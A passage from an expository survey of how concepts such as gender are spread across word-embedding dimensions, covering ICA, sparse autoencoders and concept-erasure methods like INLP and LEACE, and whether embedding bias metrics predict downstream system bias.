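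The real embedding that Murphy and colleagues made also spreads a concept over more than one coordinate. "Pear" has a weight of 0.84 on the coordinate with "raspberry" and "peach", and 0.25 on another whose top words are "peaches", "apricots" and "pears". Both coordinates are clearly about fruit, so deleting either would leave some of the concept in the other. The intrusion test can't detect this because it uses only five words per coordinate, while the average coordinate in the 300-coordinate version has nonzero values for about 3,400 words.

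Making coordinates easier to read could therefore spread gender over more of them, with female relatives on one, female jobs on another and women's first names on a third. A coordinate might also have weather words at the top and still be slightly higher for every female word than for its male counterpart. A probe would detect gender in that coordinate even though people reading its top words would not notice it.

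### Rotating towards simple coordinates

Sparse methods replace the vectors, which changes the similarities between words. In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) looked for a rotation that would make the coordinates readable and keep the similarities. Their method needs no word lists, unlike the supervised rotations described earlier. It comes from factor analysis, which psychologists use to find what questions in a questionnaire have in common.

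The method penalises words that have large values on several coordinates at once. For a word with the coordinates (x, y), the penalty is

2 × x² × y²,

which is zero if either number is zero. With more coordinates, the method adds up this term for every pair. A second penalty does the same for pairs of words on one coordinate, so that only a few words have large values there, and a setting determines the balance between the two.

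In the earlier example with "he", "she", "king" and "queen", the first penalty would favour the original axes (1.19) over the ones that separate gender cleanly (2.0), as the sparsity penalty did.

Park and colleagues did not ask people to find the outsider. They calculated a ratio instead:

(average distance from the outsider to the top words) / (average distance among the top words).

A ratio of 1 means that the outsider fits in as well as any other word. The best rotation raised the ratio from 1.258 to 1.596 for word2vec and from 1.095 to 1.289 for GloVe. The top words of one word2vec coordinate before the rotation were "mining, footballer, population, laps, settled", and those of one coordinate after it were "twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet".

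The ratio may be a poor substitute for testing with people. The sparse vectors of Faruqui and colleagues had a lower ratio than the original vectors (1.089 against 1.258 for word2vec), but people found the outsider more often with the sparse vectors in both human studies. This may be because most pairs of sparse vectors share few nonzero coordinates and so are about equally far apart. Ratios are easier to trust for comparing rotations of the same embedding.

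### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) also finds axes without using labels. Engineers developed it to separate mixed signals, such as the voices of several people speaking at once. It first rescales the embedding so that every direction has the same variance, then rotates it to make the distribution of values on each axis as different as possible from a normal distribution.

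This works because mixtures of independent signals are closer to a normal distribution than the signals are. Suppose one axis is 1 for 5% of words, say those about cars, and 0 for the rest. Its kurtosis is about 18. If a second, independent axis does the same for words about Italy, an axis halfway between the two has a kurtosis of about 10.5, closer to the normal distribution's 3. ICA would therefore put cars and Italy on separate axes. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, found roughly this in a real word2vec embedding, where "ferrari" had high values on an axis for cars and on one for Italian things. They measured an intrusion ratio of 1.57 for ICA, compared with 1.26 for a rotation from factor analysis and 1.13 for principal components.

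In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) ran the test with people. They trained word2vec vectors with 512 coordinates and tested both the words with the highest values and the words with the lowest values on every coordinate. Three annotators found the outsider 42% of the time with ICA and 31% with the original coordinates.

Those scores are lower than SPINE's partly because most ICA axes have a meaning at only one end. Musil and Mareček therefore put the highest possible score at about 50%. It should be nearer 60%, because people who guess at the meaningless ends will be right a fifth of the time. By the same reasoning, a score of 42% suggests that slightly more than half of the axes have one readable end.

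The annotators agreed on a wrong word for 12% of the lists from the original word2vec coordinates and on the true outsider for only 9%. With ICA, the figures were 8% and 19%. People evidently see patterns in lists that have none, so researchers should be careful about trusting a label they come up with from a coordinate's top words.

Musil and Mareček also gave the test to GPT-3.5, which found the outsider in 46% of the lists from ICA and 28% of those from the original coordinates, close to the human scores. The model tended to choose words in certain positions, so they asked each question five times with the words in a different order.

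Some readable axes were very narrow, such as one that collected the surnames of famous people called David. Others could be combined. For example, multiplying each word's value on an axis for sounds by its value on one for animals put "growl", "barking" and "purr" at the top. Musil and Mareček suggest looking for axes related to gender roles in the same way, as a warning that a system using the vectors could misuse that information.

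### Whether the same axes come back

If the axes reflect meaning rather than quirks of one embedding, they should recur in others. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA separately to fastText embeddings of seven languages and matched the axes by how strongly the values of translated words correlated. Many axes had a clear match in the other languages, including axes for first names, ships and the sea, and plants. Axes from BERT and from several image models also matched those from fastText. Principal components matched much less well.

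A translation test shows that the match is only partial. The group used the matched axes to find the nearest foreign word for each English word. In the standard fastText embeddings, the nearest word was the correct translation 19% of the time on average, compared with 85% for a mapping trained on pairs of translations and 1% for principal components. With a 50,000-word vocabulary, 19% is impressive for a method that uses no translations until the axes are matched, but the axes are far from universal.

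The same test shows that ICA's axes reveal nothing about the original coordinates. When Yamagiwa and colleagues randomly rotated and stretched the embeddings and repeated the experiment, ICA's accuracy barely changed, from 19.5% to 18.6%, whereas the accuracy of a mapping restricted to rotations fell from 85% to 19%. ICA finds nearly the same axes whatever coordinates it starts from. An ICA axis for gender would be a direction that stands out in the distribution of words without anyone supplying a list of male and female words, which would make it stronger evidence than a direction fitted to such a list.

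ICA also depends on a random starting point. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, ran ICA ten times on each of three fastText embeddings and grouped similar axes. Of 300 groups per language, only 118 in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese were highly consistent from run to run. They then compared the 118 best axes from each language and found 47 sets of matching axes, 26 of which included all three languages, with themes such as war, religion and film. Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched axes were similar, and their agreement with one another was only fair.

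Only a minority of the 300 axes are both stable and shared. Anyone who finds a gender axis with ICA should therefore check that it reappears in a second run.

### More concepts than coordinates

Neither ICA nor a rotation can return more axes than the embedding has coordinates. This is a serious limit for an embedding with 300 coordinates, because there are far more than 300 concepts. The POLAR framework alone used 1,468 pairs of opposites. If an embedding represents more concepts than it has coordinates, some concepts have to share axes.

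The superposition hypothesis, as *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) describes it, is that neural networks manage this by relying on the fact that only a few concepts apply at any one time. For example, two coordinates can hold three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Concept | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| fruit | 1 | 0 |
| music | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| war | −0.5 | −0.87 |

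Neither coordinate represents a single concept. But a word only about music has projections of −0.5 on the fruit direction, 1 on music and −0.5 on war, so replacing the negative numbers with zero recovers its concepts exactly. A word about both fruit and music has the vector (0.5, 0.87), and the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right concepts but at half strength. If all three concepts apply, the directions cancel out and the vector is (0, 0). The concepts can therefore share dimensions this way only if words rarely combine them.

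In 300 dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles to one another, so thousands of concepts can have directions that barely interfere. Each coordinate then contributes to the directions of many concepts, which would explain why the top words of a GloVe coordinate look like a random selection.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts by giving them more places than the original vector has. In the form that *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses, it turns a vector x into a longer list of features h and then reconstructs x:

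h = f(W x + b),  reconstruction = V h + c,

where W and V are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and f usually replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the absolute values in h).

In the example with three concepts, the rows of W would be the three directions, and a word about music would become (0, 1, 0). The sparse embeddings from 2012 and 2015 used the same idea, but their features had to be solved for word by word, while here a network calculates them directly. SPINE was already a sparse autoencoder, with different penalties. Researchers have since applied the technique to language models on a much larger scale. In 2023, a group at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for legal language and Hebrew text.

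Recent work applies the technique to embeddings again, this time of whole passages. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* applies it to the vectors that a search system compares to match queries with documents, and aims to explain both the vectors and the search results. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it as a toolkit for data analysis.

Researchers still disagree about how cleanly the features separate concepts. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* describes them as highly monosemantic (each responds to one concept). *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports redundancy and hidden polysemanticity (features that respond to several unrelated things). Redundancy matters more for locating gender, because deleting one feature would leave its duplicates in place. SPINE's human scores are another reason for caution, since by the estimate above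 people could not read about a third of its coordinates at all.

The extra features may be unnecessary in some parts of a model. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. Unlike GloVe and word2vec, those layers apply a function to each number separately, so the finding may not apply to word embeddings.

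### Splitting concepts into subdimensions

A concept that looks like one dimension may also consist of several. *Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2025) divided six broad concepts (vision, action, social life, emotion, time and space) into finer ones. It started from ratings of 17,940 Chinese words. Thirty people had scored each word from 1 to 7 on how closely it related to each concept.

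The researchers then trained a near-rotation of the word vectors from several models to give each concept its own group of coordinates. During training, the method multiplies each coordinate by random noise, with a separate noise level for each concept. A coordinate that helps predict the ratings for emotion gets a low noise level for emotion and becomes part of that group. Another term in the loss penalizes coordinates that belong to more than one group.

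This result comes closer than an intrusion test to showing which coordinates encode a concept and which don't. With the best language model, predictions from each concept's group of coordinates had an average correlation of 0.83 with the ratings for that concept and 0.15 with the ratings for the other five. Static embeddings had lower correlations between a group's predictions and the ratings for its own concept, at 0.74 for word2vec and 0.54 for GloVe.

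The separation depended on a term that discourages sharing. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, one model's groups of coordinates predicted the other concepts as well as their own, with a correlation of 0.83 for both. Even with the term, some coordinates belong to no group, and the scores don't measure how much information about emotion or vision those coordinates hold. The probes were also linear, so they could have missed information stored in other ways.

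Zhang and colleagues next ran PCA within each group and kept 20 of the 23 components. The emotion group split into emotional load, negative feeling and positive feeling, and the social life group split into conflict and collaboration. The action group had six components, including one for small movements such as blinking and one for bowing and kneeling. The words at the opposite end of a component were mostly unrelated to it, much as in ICA.

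The labels are less certain than the numbers. Language models proposed the labels from the top words, and the published lists show eight of the top 20 words, chosen because they fit the label. Even so, the list for "historical change" includes "poverty alleviation" and "Friday" as well as ancient dynasties. An intrusion test with people would have been a useful check.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the components with brain scans of 12 people who had listened to about five hours of stories. For each small volume of the brain, they trained a linear model to predict activity from the words in the story. The human ratings predicted activity in more regions than the components did for vision and action, but in fewer for emotion and time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models trained only on text capture abstract concepts better than sensory ones. But the components supply several numbers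 per word and the ratings only one, which could improve the components' predictions even if they were no closer to how the brain represents meaning.

Some subdimensions overlap in the brain maps. Collaboration, positive feeling and dynasties, for example, all involved some of the same regions. The maps may exaggerate the separation, because they assign each small volume to the component with the largest weight, even if another component's weight is almost as large.

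## What can be recovered after a dimension is removed

A coordinate on which "mother", "aunt" and "sister" score highest may share its gender information with many other coordinates. Researchers can test this by removing the supposed gender dimension and looking for gender information in what is left. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, did this for two embeddings that other researchers had built to reduce bias. One was the Google News embedding after neutralise and equalise, which subtracts a gender direction from gender-neutral words. The other was GN-GloVe, which reserves one coordinate for gender.

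They started from the observation that subtracting one direction out of 300 hardly changes how similar most neutral words are to one another. After the edit, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which also leaned female before the edit.

### Old labels in edited vectors

Gonen and Goldberg took the 50,000 most frequent words, dropped the ones that each method lists as gendered by definition, and measured the bias of the rest by their projection on the he–she direction in the unedited embedding. They then tested how much of this original bias the edited vectors still revealed:

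| | Google News | After neutralise and equalise | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster that matches their original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Unseen words classified correctly | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation between original bias and neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The first row shows how well k-means, a clustering algorithm, separated the 500 most male-biased words from the 500 most female-biased words. K-means sorts vectors into two groups by closeness, without using labels, so a score of 50% would mean that the groups are unrelated to gender. The second row shows the result for a non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested on the other 4,000. The last two rows compare a word's original bias with the share of male-biased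 words among its nearest neighbours.

They also ran three WEATs with male and female first names. All three associations remained statistically significant in both edited embeddings, although the one for science and art was only just significant after neutralise and equalise (p = 0.047).

Both edits therefore fail the necessity test, if the edited vectors really lacked the dimension. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. They are less worried about odd analogies than about programs that learn from the vectors. A program that screens job applications could learn to mark down some stereotypically female words and then mark down others too, without using the word "she".

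### Whether GN-GloVe still had its gender coordinate

The GN-GloVe results are evidence about the other coordinates only if Gonen and Goldberg first deleted the one reserved for gender. They used the vectors that Zhao and colleagues released and mention that the gender coordinate can be left out, but they don't say whether they did so.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, tested the released vectors with and without the gender coordinate. With it, the clusters matched the original bias for at least 99.9% of words, whether they used the 100, 500 or 1,000 most biased words of each gender. Without it, the scores for the same three list sizes were 100%, 99.7% and 88.5%. Only the vectors without the coordinate scored below 99%, so Gonen and Goldberg's 85.6% suggests that they had deleted it. The match with 88.5% is loose because the two groups used different word lists.

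Wang and colleagues deleted the coordinate that GN-GloVe reserves for gender, and most of the clustering remained. The WEAT effect size for career and family was 1.76 without the coordinate, compared with 1.82 for the full GN-GloVe vectors and 1.81 for ordinary GloVe. For mathematics and art, the effect size was higher without the coordinate (1.43) than with it (1.21). These associations are therefore almost entirely outside the reserved coordinate.

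### How neutral words come to share a bias

Indirect bias is bias in the similarities among neutral words, and it can exist without any link to "he" or "she" in the finished embedding. In *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, George, Chew and Needell explain how it arises, using the words "engineer", "handsome" and "sentimental" as an example. If a text mostly uses "engineer" and "handsome" for men and "sentimental" for women, "handsome" will occur near "engineer" more often than "sentimental" does, even if nobody believes that engineers are especially handsome.

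The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a text calls male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones, and two thirds of its engineers are men. If half were men instead, the rate of "handsome" near "engineer" would change by a factor of

(½ × 3 + ½ × 1) / (⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 1) = 6/7.

About a seventh of the association between the two words is therefore due to the imbalance in who the engineers are.

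George and colleagues measured such links with a WEAT that contains only stereotypically male and female professions and adjectives, with no names or pronouns. The median effect size over ten GloVe training runs was 1.14. Swapping words like "he" and "she" in the training text, a common way to reduce bias, only lowered it to 1.03. The small drop makes sense because the swap doesn't change how often "handsome" occurs near "engineer". When they instead corrected the co-occurrence counts with a calculation similar to the one above, the effect size fell to 0.81. Much of the association remained, so either the correction is incomplete or some of the link has another source.

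### Removing one component after another

If one direction isn't enough, removing more may help. When Kresin and colleagues removed the principal components of gendered pair differences one after another, direct bias nearly vanished, but WEAT scores followed no clear pattern. When they removed each component on its own, only the first had much effect on direct bias, and none had much effect on WEAT scores. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%.

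How notable 48% is depends on the number of word pairs, which Kresin and colleagues don't report. There were presumably more than ten, because with ten pairs the first ten components would account for all of the variance. With 20 unrelated pairs, an average component would account for 5%, so 48% would be a clear concentration.

A bigger uncertainty is whether Kresin and colleagues centred the data. They assume that the pair differences average to zero, which can't be true if the differences all run from the female word to the male word and share a gender direction. Their formula uses the differences as they are and would find that direction, but standard PCA software would subtract the average first and so lose it.

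We can't tell from the drop in direct bias which of these happened, because the paper doesn't specify whether the bias was measured along an independent direction, such as he–she, or along the first component itself.

Each further removal also distorted the embedding. The average distance between a word's old and new vectors necessarily grew with every component removed, because each removal subtracts another part at right angles to the earlier ones. The overlap between a word's old and new lists of nearest neighbours is more informative, and it declined overall. There was no comparison with removing random directions, so we can't tell whether removing the gendered components did more damage than removing any others would have.

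Kresin and colleagues conclude that associative bias is spread over many dimensions, but their results support only the narrower claim that it doesn't lie in any one of these components. Career words and family words may not differ in the way "he" and "she" do, so the bias in a WEAT could lie in a few directions that are absent from the pair differences.

### Removing directions until linear classifiers fail

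Word pairs limit the search to directions that people think of. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used classifiers to find the directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeatedly trains a linear classifier and subtracts its directions. Other groups later ran INLP on BERT and on the LSTM with a dominant gender coordinate.

Ravfogel and colleagues took 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words from GloVe, labelled by their projection on he–she, and ran 35 rounds. Gender then disappeared by several measures. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. The overlap between k-means clusters and gender, on a scale where unrelated groupings score zero, fell from 100% to 0.31%. The three WEATs with first names were no longer significant.

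By other measures, much of the bias remained. A small neural network recovered the original bias of 85.0% of the words. For professions, the correlation between original bias and neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Oddly, a non-linear classifier of the type Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than guessing on the same vectors. A single failed probe, even a non-linear one, is therefore poor evidence that a concept has been removed.

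Removing learned directions was far more effective than removing hand-picked ones. A linear classifier scored 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, but it still scored 80.7% after removing ten directions given by word pairs such as "she" and "he". Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the gender subspace spans dozens to hundreds of directions. With three labels, each round can remove up to three directions, so 35 rounds could remove as many as 105 of the 300.

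### Why the number of rounds doesn't count gender directions

A theorem in *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) undercuts that conclusion. It shows that a linear classifier can achieve a lower training loss than a constant guess if and only if the groups' average vectors are not all the same.

One half of the proof starts with male and female words that have the same average vector. Any linear classifier gives each word a score, and a group's average score is the score of its average vector, so the two groups have the same average score. The usual training losses are convex, so replacing each word's score with its group's average never increases the average loss. All words then have the same score, so a constant guess is at least as good as the classifier.

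With two groups, the averages differ along only one direction, so removing that direction makes them equal. With more groups, the number of such directions is at most one less than the number of groups. Belrose and colleagues tested this on 18 parts of speech in BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. After INLP had removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing.

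INLP needs so many rounds because the direction a classifier uses is generally not the direction between the two groups' averages. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, female words average (1, 0) and male words average (−1, 0), but the best linear classifier uses weights of 1 and −0.8. INLP removes this direction. Along the remaining direction, the averages are still 0.62 and −0.62, so a new classifier is right 68% of the time. INLP then has to remove that direction too, which leaves nothing of the two coordinates. Removing only the direction (1, 0) would have been enough, since coordinate 2 has the same distribution in both groups.

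Any direction that isn't at right angles to the difference between the male and female averages predicts gender at least a little. There are always many such directions, and INLP can remove dozens of them before the difference is gone. The number of rounds therefore reflects how INLP works more than how an embedding stores gender.

LEACE removes the difference with the smallest possible change to the vectors. It rescales the embedding so that every direction has the same variance, removes the direction between the averages, and undoes the rescaling:

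new vector = x − W⁺ P W (x − m),

where x is the old vector, m is the average of all vectors, W does the rescaling, W⁺ undoes it, and P projects onto the direction to remove. The guarantee holds for the words used to calculate the averages. On other words, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, the averages may still differ.

The theorem also implies that deleting a set of coordinates prevents linear classifiers from detecting gender exactly when the male and female averages are equal on every remaining coordinate. An embedding can therefore have a single gender direction, whose removal stops every linear classifier from detecting gender, even when gender is spread over hundreds of coordinates.

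### What linear removal leaves

Like DensRay, LEACE misses differences between groups with the same average. Suppose that, on some coordinate, half the male words are at −2 and half at 2, while half the female words are at −0.5 and half at 0.5. Both groups average zero, so LEACE would leave this coordinate alone, but a non-linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly by their distance from zero.

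A simple threshold that labels every word above 1 as male is still right for three quarters of the words. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about training loss rather than accuracy. A linear classifier trained in the usual way would learn a weight of zero, so it would not find this threshold.

Real embeddings contain a lot of such information. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) applied LEACE to about 22,000 GloVe vectors whose male, female and neutral labels were again based on a gender direction. A small neural network could still tell male-biased from female-biased words 96.3% of the time.

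To remove the rest, they trained a projection that makes the whole distributions of the groups match, rather than only their averages. It compares the groups with a kernel, a measure of similarity that takes every feature of the distributions into account. The user decides how many dimensions to keep. The results were best when they first removed the difference between the averages:

| Dimensions kept | Accuracy of a non-linear probe | Neighbours kept | Agreement with human similarity ratings |
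|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (original) | 100% | 100% | 0.70 |
| 298 (LEACE) | 96.3% | 94% | 0.69 |
| 250 | 80.6% | 84% | 0.68 |
| 200 | 65.2% | 81% | 0.64 |
| 125 | 51.8% | 76% | 0.64 |
| 25 | 50.1% | 66% | 0.49 |

Guessing would score 50% on the probe. For each word, the third column compares the nearest half of the words before and after the edit, so a random embedding would also score 50%.

By this measure, hiding gender from a neural network requires removing more than half the dimensions. The projection can only delete whole directions, even those that contain just a trace of gender, so 175 should not be read as the number of gender dimensions, for much the same reason as with INLP. An earlier method called FaRM, which passes the vectors through a neural network instead, lowered the probe's score to 52.7% with 295 dimensions left, but agreement with human ratings dropped to 0.57. The training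 details also matter. When Saillenfest and Lemberger trained their projection on batches of 512 words instead of all the words at once, the probe scored 62.5% at 125 dimensions.

### Was the gender direction just badly estimated?

Gender may still be recoverable because the wrong direction was removed. Wang and colleagues suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction. They retrained GloVe after duplicating the sentences that contained "boy", which made the word more common without changing its contexts. The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", and its angles to the other pairs' difference vectors also changed. Duplicating the sentences that contained "daughter" had a similar effect.

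Their method, Double-Hard Debias, therefore removes one of the main directions of variation in the embedding before it removes the gender direction. The table shows how well clusters still matched the original bias:

| Most biased words of each gender | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, gender direction removed | 59.0% | 62.1% | 68.1% |
| GloVe, Double-Hard Debias | 51.5% | 55.5% | 59.5% |
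| word2vec, gender direction removed | 79.5% | 74.3% | 79.8% |
| word2vec, Double-Hard Debias | 71.0% | 52.3% | 56.7% |

These improvements are partly a result of how the extra direction was chosen. Wang and colleagues tried removing each candidate and kept the one that lowered the clustering score most. They picked the second principal component for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec, and did not check that either one represents frequency. The WEAT for career and family played no part in the choice, and its effect size in GloVe was 1.55 with only the gender direction removed and 1.53 with both directions removed.

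Clustering is also a fragile measure. Gonen and Goldberg got 92.5% for word2vec after neutralise and equalise, while Wang and colleagues got 74.3% with the same number of words. One difference is that Wang and colleagues did not scale the vectors to length 1. K-means finds only the most prominent split in the data, so if that split is between common and rare words, the score can be close to 50% even though gender is easy to read from the vectors. *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) reports a score of 66% after training an embedding against an opposing network, compared with 88.9% after subtracting a gender direction. But that embedding came from a single novella with 1,312 different words, which is too little text to support a general conclusion.

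The LEACE results are a stronger argument against this explanation. LEACE calculates its direction from the averages of thousands of labelled words rather than from ten pairs, and no other single direction would do better against linear classifiers. After that direction was removed, a non-linear probe could still recover gender almost perfectly. A poor estimate of the direction may explain some of what Gonen and Goldberg found, but not most of it.

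### Topics that go with gender

The more serious alternative is that the classifiers recover topics. Gonen and Goldberg's female-biased words include "bra", "breastfeeding", "sew" and "diets", and their male-biased words include "rookie", "teammates", "training_camp" and "knee_surgery". A classifier that learns to separate sport from clothes and health will sort these words correctly without further information about gender.

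Ravfogel and colleagues make a similar point about their neighbour test. "Chemist" may still count as male-biased after the edit because it is close to other scientific professions that were male-biased before it. Those words could be close to "chemist" simply because they are also about science.

Topics could also produce the non-linear traces. In the example with male words at −2 and 2, the words at −2 might be about sport and those at 2 about war, with words about fashion and family in between. LEACE makes the averages of the two groups equal but leaves the topics in separate places. A neural network can then learn which places hold male words, so the non-linear traces it finds may be the topics themselves.

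These studies split their words into training and test sets at random, so a classifier may train on "midwife" and be tested on "nurse", and we can't tell from its accuracy whether it learned gender or topic. Training on some topics and testing on others would be more informative, for example training on words about sport and fashion and testing on words about science and art. If accuracy fell to chance, the recovered gender would be a by-product of topic, but if it stayed high, the vectors would contain something about gender that different topics share. The labels are another weakness. They all come from projections in the original embedding, so a classifier that predicts them recovers a word's old position, which only approximates what people would call a stereotype.

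The name-based WEAT results are harder to explain by topic alone. "Amy" and "John" aren't about family or careers, yet the association between such names and these topics survived in both of the edited embeddings that Gonen and Goldberg tested. Names do occur in different contexts, though, and the stereotype comes from those contexts.

### Whether complete removal would erase legitimate meaning

If gender and topic are correlated, one can't remove every trace of gender and keep the topic. For example, in an invented embedding, coordinate 1 is 1 for science words and −1 for art words, and coordinate 2 is 0.5 for male-biased words and −0.5 for female-biased words. Science words make up 80% of the male-biased words and 20% of the female-biased words.

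The male-biased words then average 0.6 on coordinate 1 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1), and the female-biased words average −0.6. Coordinate 1 contains nothing but topic, but it still predicts gender. Over both coordinates, the averages differ by (1.2, 1), so an edit that makes them equal has to remove a mixture of topic and gender. One number per word remains:

| Words | Original vector | After removal |
|---|---|---|
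| Science, male-biased | (1, 0.5) | 0.26 |
| Science, female-biased | (1, −0.5) | 1.02 |
| Art, male-biased | (−1, 0.5) | −1.02 |
| Art, female-biased | (−1, −0.5) | −0.26 |

Weighted by how common each kind of word is, male-biased and female-biased words now both average zero. But anyone who knows that a word is about science can still tell its gender from whether its value is 0.26 or 1.02. The edit also distorts the meaning of male-biased science words by moving them closer to art words than female-biased science words are.

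He and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. Whenever a two-valued task label, such as science or art, is associated with gender, no edit can hide gender from linear classifiers both overall and within each value of the label while keeping a linear signal for the task. In the example, if male-biased and female-biased words had the same average within science and within art, their overall averages could differ only because of topic, and making those equal too would require removing the topic signal.

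Their experiments, which used images, showed the same conflict. In chest X-rays, chest tubes are strongly associated with collapsed lungs. After LEACE removed the information about tubes, one could still detect them among patients with the same diagnosis, and the diagnosis became harder to predict.

For text, researchers have measured the loss of other information using short biographies labelled with gender and profession. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) warns that erasing gender can make professions harder to predict, because some are strongly associated with gender. The loss is small if only linear classifiers must be prevented from predicting gender. With BERT vectors, LEACE lowered the accuracy for professions from 79.3% to 77.3%. The loss was much larger when neural networks also had to be prevented from doing so. When Saillenfest and Lemberger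 reduced the accuracy for gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, the accuracy for professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

Newer methods remove gender with less damage to other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a method that lowered the accuracy of predicting gender to about 57% on vectors from a DeepSeek model, while professions could still be predicted with 76% accuracy. At the same accuracy for gender, an earlier method, Obliviator, kept between 50% and 70% accuracy for professions. On LLaMA vectors, where gender remained somewhat easier to predict (63%), the new method kept about 81%. Some of the damage in older experiments was therefore avoidable, but not the part that follows from real correlations between gender and profession.

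George and colleagues ask how far apart stereotyped words should be in an unbiased embedding. One can often guess a word's stereotype from its legitimate meaning, so a clustering score of 50% may be the wrong goal. An alternative proposed by He and colleagues is to remove the differences between groups within each value of the task label and keep the differences between those values. In the invented embedding, this means deleting coordinate 2. Male-biased and female-biased science words would then have the same vector, and "chemist" would stay with the sciences. A classifier could still guess the original bias of 80% of the words just from whether they are about science or art.

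## Whether editing the dimension changes what a system does

People edit word vectors to change the systems that use them, but they can't learn from a probe whether an edit will do so. One encouraging result comes from GN-GloVe, where dropping the gender coordinate narrowed the gap between stereotyped and reversed sentences in pronoun resolution by 4.4 points. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, asked whether less bias in the vectors generally means less bias in the system. They knew of no earlier research that had checked this, although much work depended on it.

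### Bias in the vectors and bias in the system

The group trained word2vec and fastText embeddings and used them to build systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to in English sentences and systems that detect hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For each embedding, they compared the WEAT effect size with the system's bias, which they measured as a gap between two groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) or recall. In the English tweets, for example, the groups were men and women as targets of abuse.

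They raised and lowered the bias to get embeddings with many different amounts of it. One method dropped some stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentences from the training text. The other moved the finished vectors, for example by pulling "analyst" towards "she" and pushing "housekeeper" away from it. After each change, they trained a new system on the embedding.

WEAT did not consistently predict a system's bias. The two were moderately correlated only for word2vec in pronoun resolution. FastText showed no significant correlation on the same task. In English hate speech detection, the recall gap rose with WEAT when the researchers had moved the vectors and fell with it when they had changed the text, so there was no overall relationship. In Spanish, no positive correlation appeared for either gender or migrants unless the researchers split the data further.

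Even the direction of the bias depended on the embedding algorithm. Before any edits, the English system using fastText was 10 points more precise on abuse aimed at men than on abuse aimed at women, but using word2vec it was 4 points less precise.

The word lists explain part of this. The standard WEATs for gender are about career and family, mathematics and art, or science and art, while the pronoun test is about jobs such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiment with 45 embeddings and took the WEAT words from the data that tested each system. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and gender bias in the system, over both algorithms and several measures of the gap:

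| System | Standard WEAT words | Words from the system's test |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech detection | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

For pronouns, the negative result became strongly positive. But Katô and Miyao used each set of words both to take the measurement and to choose which vectors to edit, so the two columns also reflect different edits. The edits in the right-hand column moved the jobs that appear in the pronoun test, whereas those in the left-hand column mostly moved other words and so may have had little effect on how the system treated those jobs.

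Moving job words relative to "he" and "she" predictably changes a pronoun-resolution system's behavior, but doesn't remove its bias completely. At a WEAT score of zero, the system's F1 score was still about 10 points higher on stereotyped sentences. Hate speech is harder to predict from word vectors, perhaps because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful.

Neither study removed a gender direction. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues deliberately excluded such methods because subtracting a direction hardly changes which words are neighbours. They expected subtraction to lower WEAT scores without changing what the system does, but they did not test this.

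### Changing units while a model runs

In those experiments, each system learned its task after the edit, so it could relearn stereotypes from its training examples and from whatever the edit had left in the vectors. In another kind of experiment, researchers change chosen numbers inside a trained model while it processes a sentence.

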